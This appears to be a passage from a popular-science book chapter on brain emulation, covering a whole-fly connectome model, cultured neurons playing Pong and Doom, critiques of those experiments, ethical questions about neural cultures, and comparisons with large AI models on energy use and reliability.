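A model of a brain can match the brain's behaviour without working in the same way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a simulation, and reserves "emulation" for a model that matches the behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would contain the memory or report that there wasn't one.

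The best-known model at the scale of a whole brain is of an adult fruit fly. Philip Shiu, who also helped to write the emulation report, published it with colleagues in 2024. It contains more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, which other scientists had traced from electron microscope images of a real fly. Each neuron follows a very simple equation:

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*₀)

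The voltage *v* drifts back towards its resting value *v*₀ unless input *g* pushes it away, and *τ* sets how quickly it moves. If *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *v* resets. The spike then changes *g* in each neuron that the firing neuron connects to, raising it if the firing neuron's transmitter excites and lowering it if the transmitter inhibits. The size of the change depends on the number of synapses between the two cells.

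Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. Activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart, as it does when a real fly tastes sugar. They compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, in which light can switch chosen neurons on or off, and most of the predictions they tested were correct. They also used the model to identify a small group of neurons that make a fly clean its antennae.

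This is impressive given how much the model leaves out. All its neurons have the same electrical properties, and none fires without stimulation. It has no gap junctions, no hormones or other diffusing signals, and no learning. A hungry fly will extend its proboscis for a weaker sugar solution than a well-fed one will, but the model has no equivalent of hunger. The wiring seems to be enough to predict which neurons take part in some reflexes, but the model lacks most of what makes a fly's behaviour flexible.

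It also has no body. Researchers can connect brain models to simulated bodies, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours this way. Such demonstrations need the same scrutiny as the linked rats. If a separate program coordinates a simulated fly's six legs, we can learn little about its brain model from seeing it walk.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell them apart. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a young zebrafish and half the neurons of *C. elegans*. Without such recordings, modellers know which cells are connected but have to guess much of how they respond.

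Scale is also an obstacle to mapping larger brains. The cost of tracing a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. Computing power is less of an obstacle. One modern graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a mouse's brain, although the model would need several times more memory than the processor has.

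Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as an open question which biological details an emulation needs, and they leave consciousness out of their report. The fly model is also of little help in studying consciousness, because it reproduces the spread of activity behind a few reflexes, and scientists disagree about whether a real fly feels anything when it tastes sugar.

### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers working with cultured neurons start from living material and try to make it perform a chosen task. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, described DishBrain. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the culture, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which of two areas of the culture was more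 active.

Hitting a ball has no built-in reward for a culture, so the researchers used Karl Friston's free energy principle to choose the feedback. The culture received a brief, regular signal after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. If neurons tend to change in ways that make their input more predictable, they should miss less often over time. Rallies got somewhat longer over 20-minute sessions, and they did not improve in the same way in cultures that received no feedback. This supports the claim that feedback changed the cells' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for the principle, because random bursts might just disrupt the activity that came before a miss, leaving the activity that led to hits more likely to persist.

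The title of the 2022 paper said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balci and many other researchers objected in the same journal that the experiment had shown neither sentience nor intelligence. The critics had the better argument, because most people use "sentience" to mean a capacity to feel, while the 2022 definition would include a thermostat that learned a household's habits. Kagan himself now warns against attributing feelings to the cultures. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, he compares asking whether they like a game to asking whether a computer likes the reward in its program.

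### Testing what the cells contribute

Cortical Labs now sells a device called the CL1 for $35,000 (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). It keeps up to about 800,000 neurons alive for as long as six months. In the most careful test of the device so far, by the company and the Honda Research Institute, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (*Embodied Neurocomputation*, 2026) connected 26 cultures to a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid. A signal to the culture indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Activity in three separate areas of the culture then determined whether the creature turned left, moved forward or turned right.

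The software turned smells into pulses, and spikes into moves, by rules that stayed fixed throughout each trial, so it could not learn. The pulses went to the middle of the culture, equally far from all three output areas. For the creature to choose well, activity had to spread from the middle to a different output area for each smell, and only the cells could make that happen.

Zhou and colleagues tried about 1,300 combinations of pulse settings over more than 4,000 hours. They then measured how often the creature made the correct move for the smell over five episodes of 30 steps. Guessing would give the correct move 33 per cent of the time.

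| | Episode 1 | Episode 3 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 36% | 53% |
| Best 10% of settings | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with output areas swapped | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| Same settings, no cells | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The control without cells is the most valuable part of the study, because it shows that the electronics could not do the task alone. The improvement in the top row is less certain. Zhou and colleagues chose the best settings by their scores, and in any set of noisy runs some will score well by luck. The improvement shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 7 when the group widens to the best 10 per cent. It also comes mostly in the last two episodes, so longer runs would help show whether it lasts. Still, good settings found in one set of cultures also produced learning in others, which is harder to explain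 by luck alone.

They also report that the cultures beat a small artificial neural network, a deep Q-network, by 18 to 25 per cent after the same number of steps. The network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. But they did not compare the cultures with simpler methods. A program with three rules, one for each smell, would make the right move every time, and a learning program that kept a small table of smells and moves would probably have learned those rules quickly.

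In October 2026, Cortical Labs announced preliminary results for 15 linked CL1s. New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* reports that joining seven of them raised symbol-recognition accuracy from around 80 per cent to 99 per cent. Majority voting could explain most of this gain. If seven cultures are each right 80 per cent of the time on a two-way choice and err independently, their majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. With more symbols to choose from, the wrong votes would be split, which would raise that figure. The company's scientists say that a culture may do well one day and badly the next, the kind of unreliability that von Neumann meant redundancy to overcome.

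Some work with cultured tissue involves no learning by the cells. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* describes an experiment at the University of Bristol with *organoids*, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. A touch sensor scanned Braille letters, and a computer turned the readings into pulses sent to the organoids. The organoids received no training, but a conventional program learned to identify the letters from their responses, with 61 per cent accuracy for one organoid and 83 per cent for three together.

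### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video in which about 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 appeared to play Doom, a 1993 game in which the player shoots enemies in corridors. They played like a beginner and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software, which does much more than the software in the grid experiment.

Doom's screen has far too much detail to send to a culture directly, so an artificial neural network called the encoder takes in the game and determines which electrodes to pulse and how strongly. The neurons fire, and a second program, the decoder, converts the number of spikes at each electrode into moves. A standard learning algorithm adjusts the encoder to increase the reward, and can adjust the decoder too.

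This arrangement makes it hard to tell which part of the system produces the skill. Suppose pulsing one corner of the culture always produces spikes there, and the decoder translates those spikes as "turn left". If the encoder learns to use this link, it could determine every move while the neurons only relay its signals.

In the notes that accompany the *doom-neuron* code, Cole replies that learning stops completely if random spikes or silence replace the cells' real spikes. But that would also happen if the cells were only relaying signals. Cole also reports that rewards kept rising after he froze the encoder. This is better evidence, though the decoder can keep learning under the code's default settings, and Cole gives no figures. To show that the cells had learned, someone would have to freeze both the encoder and the decoder and still see improvement, as Zhou and colleagues did in their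 much simpler game.

Some of the criticism has gone too far. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", that is, to choose the moves itself. In Cole's notes, the remark is about an optional, more complex decoder. The decoder in the filmed run was a plain weighted sum of the spikes, which has much less room to play the game on its own.

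A few days later, Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested the software with a simulated signal in place of living neurons. The player passed a modest score in 27 per cent of episodes with this signal, 7 per cent when noise replaced it and 8 per cent with no signal. Buntz reasonably concludes that the decoder was not ignoring its input. But the result also weakens Cole's argument, because removing the signal hurt performance even though there were no cells that could learn. The scores varied widely with the random numbers used to start each run, so none of these percentages is very precise.

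Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contributed something. A layer that responds in complicated ways and briefly retains traces of earlier input can help a program learn even if the layer itself never improves. On the published evidence, the cells used to play Doom gave at least this kind of help, and the conventional software did most of what we would call playing the game.

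### What we might owe a culture

None of these experiments shows that a culture feels anything. Veja's *Computadores com neurônios humanos inauguram nova era da IA*, a Brazilian news report, describes the worry that rudimentary experience might arise in such devices but notes that nobody has demonstrated it. Demonstrating it would be hard because a culture cannot report on itself. Its only behaviour is what the software produces from its spikes, so the same culture could steer a paddle or fire a gun, depending on the program.

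The theories discussed earlier disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that cultured neurons have experiences. A functionalist will find little in the cells' organisation that resembles an animal's brain. The Doom culture had more neurons than a fruit fly, but a fly's neurons form specialised circuits for seeing, walking and feeding, while the culture's connect without any such plan. A biological naturalist has more reason to worry, because the cells are alive and do everything that living neurons do. Someone who dismisses experience in a chatbot because it runs on silicon cannot dismiss it in a culture for the same reason. Seth's version of biological naturalism offers a different reason to dismiss it, since a culture has no body to regulate and a machine controls its temperature and food.

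Random stimulation, when used as feedback, works as a punishment in the sense that the cells' activity tends to change after it. That does not make it unpleasant, and a culture has none of the pathways that carry pain in an animal. But if researchers build larger and more organised cultures, and choose signals because the tissue changes its activity to avoid them, they will have recreated part of the role of pain in the same kind of tissue as an animal's brain. It would be sensible to decide in advance what size or kind of organisation should call for limits, because the tissue might already have suffered by the time the evidence was clear.

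The cells also come from people. Kagan told Scientific American that a small sample of blood or skin can produce an indefinite supply of neurons. Even if the culture feels nothing, a donor who agreed to medical research might object to a company selling their neurons inside a games-playing computer, so consent forms should mention such uses.

### What ordinary chips do without copying neurons

The most capable artificial systems copy very little of the brain. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that most professional mathematicians could not solve outside their own speciality. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98 per cent. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, five points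 higher on an index that combines many tests, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These models are not emulations as Zanichelli and colleagues use the term. They have no spikes, no membranes and nothing corresponding to the map of a brain. They show that at least some demanding cognitive capacities do not depend on the biological details that make neurons hard to copy. They leave open whether experience depends on those details, since both a functionalist and Seth would expect a good enough program to score highly in mathematics.

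Some abilities have been harder to reproduce. Kagan says the best learning programs are still worse than a person at walking into a stranger's house and making a cup of tea. Artificial Analysis has begun to test how well language models understand and plan actions in the physical world, but it calls the test a research preview and is still adding harder tasks.

### Tasks, energy and dependability

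A dish of neurons needs a machine to keep it alive, and that equipment uses nearly all the power. Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1s and found a median of 22.7 watts. If the cells use as much energy as the average neuron in a brain, 800,000 of them need only about 0.2 milliwatts. Supporters of biological computing often cite figures for a whole human brain rather than a dish of neurons. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Feng Guo, an engineer who works with organoids, told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times as much power to match it.

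Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1's power consumption with the roughly 600 watts of a workstation with a graphics processor, but their task doesn't require such a machine. At the settings that worked best, each move took the culture 6 to 12 seconds, including feedback, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes. At the CL1's 22.7 watts, that is 20,000 to 41,000 joules, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for at least half an hour. Their artificial comparison network has only eight units in its middle layer, so a phone could train and run it for 150 moves in well under a second. Silicon would use far less energy for this task, although the living cells needed fewer attempts to learn it.

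| System | What it has done | Power | How dependably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Everything people do, including making tea in a strange kitchen | About 20 W | Varies with sleep, attention and practice |
| CL1 culture | Steered towards food on a small grid | 22.7 W for the whole unit | Right move 53% of the time at best, against 33% for guessing |
| Large AI model | Research-level mathematics and office work | Depends on the task, on data-centre chips | Right on all five attempts for 62.5% of spreadsheet questions |

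The last figure is for GPT-6.2 Astra and comes from OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be right about 91 per cent of the time on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. The model is far less dependable than the transistors, which carry out its program almost perfectly. The program uses random numbers to choose words and has learned imperfect methods, so it can give a wrong answer or change a right one.

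Whatever a culture learns is also mortal in Hinton's sense, because it is lost when the cells die. Zhou and colleagues could reuse their pulse settings with new cultures, but each culture had to learn the grid for itself.
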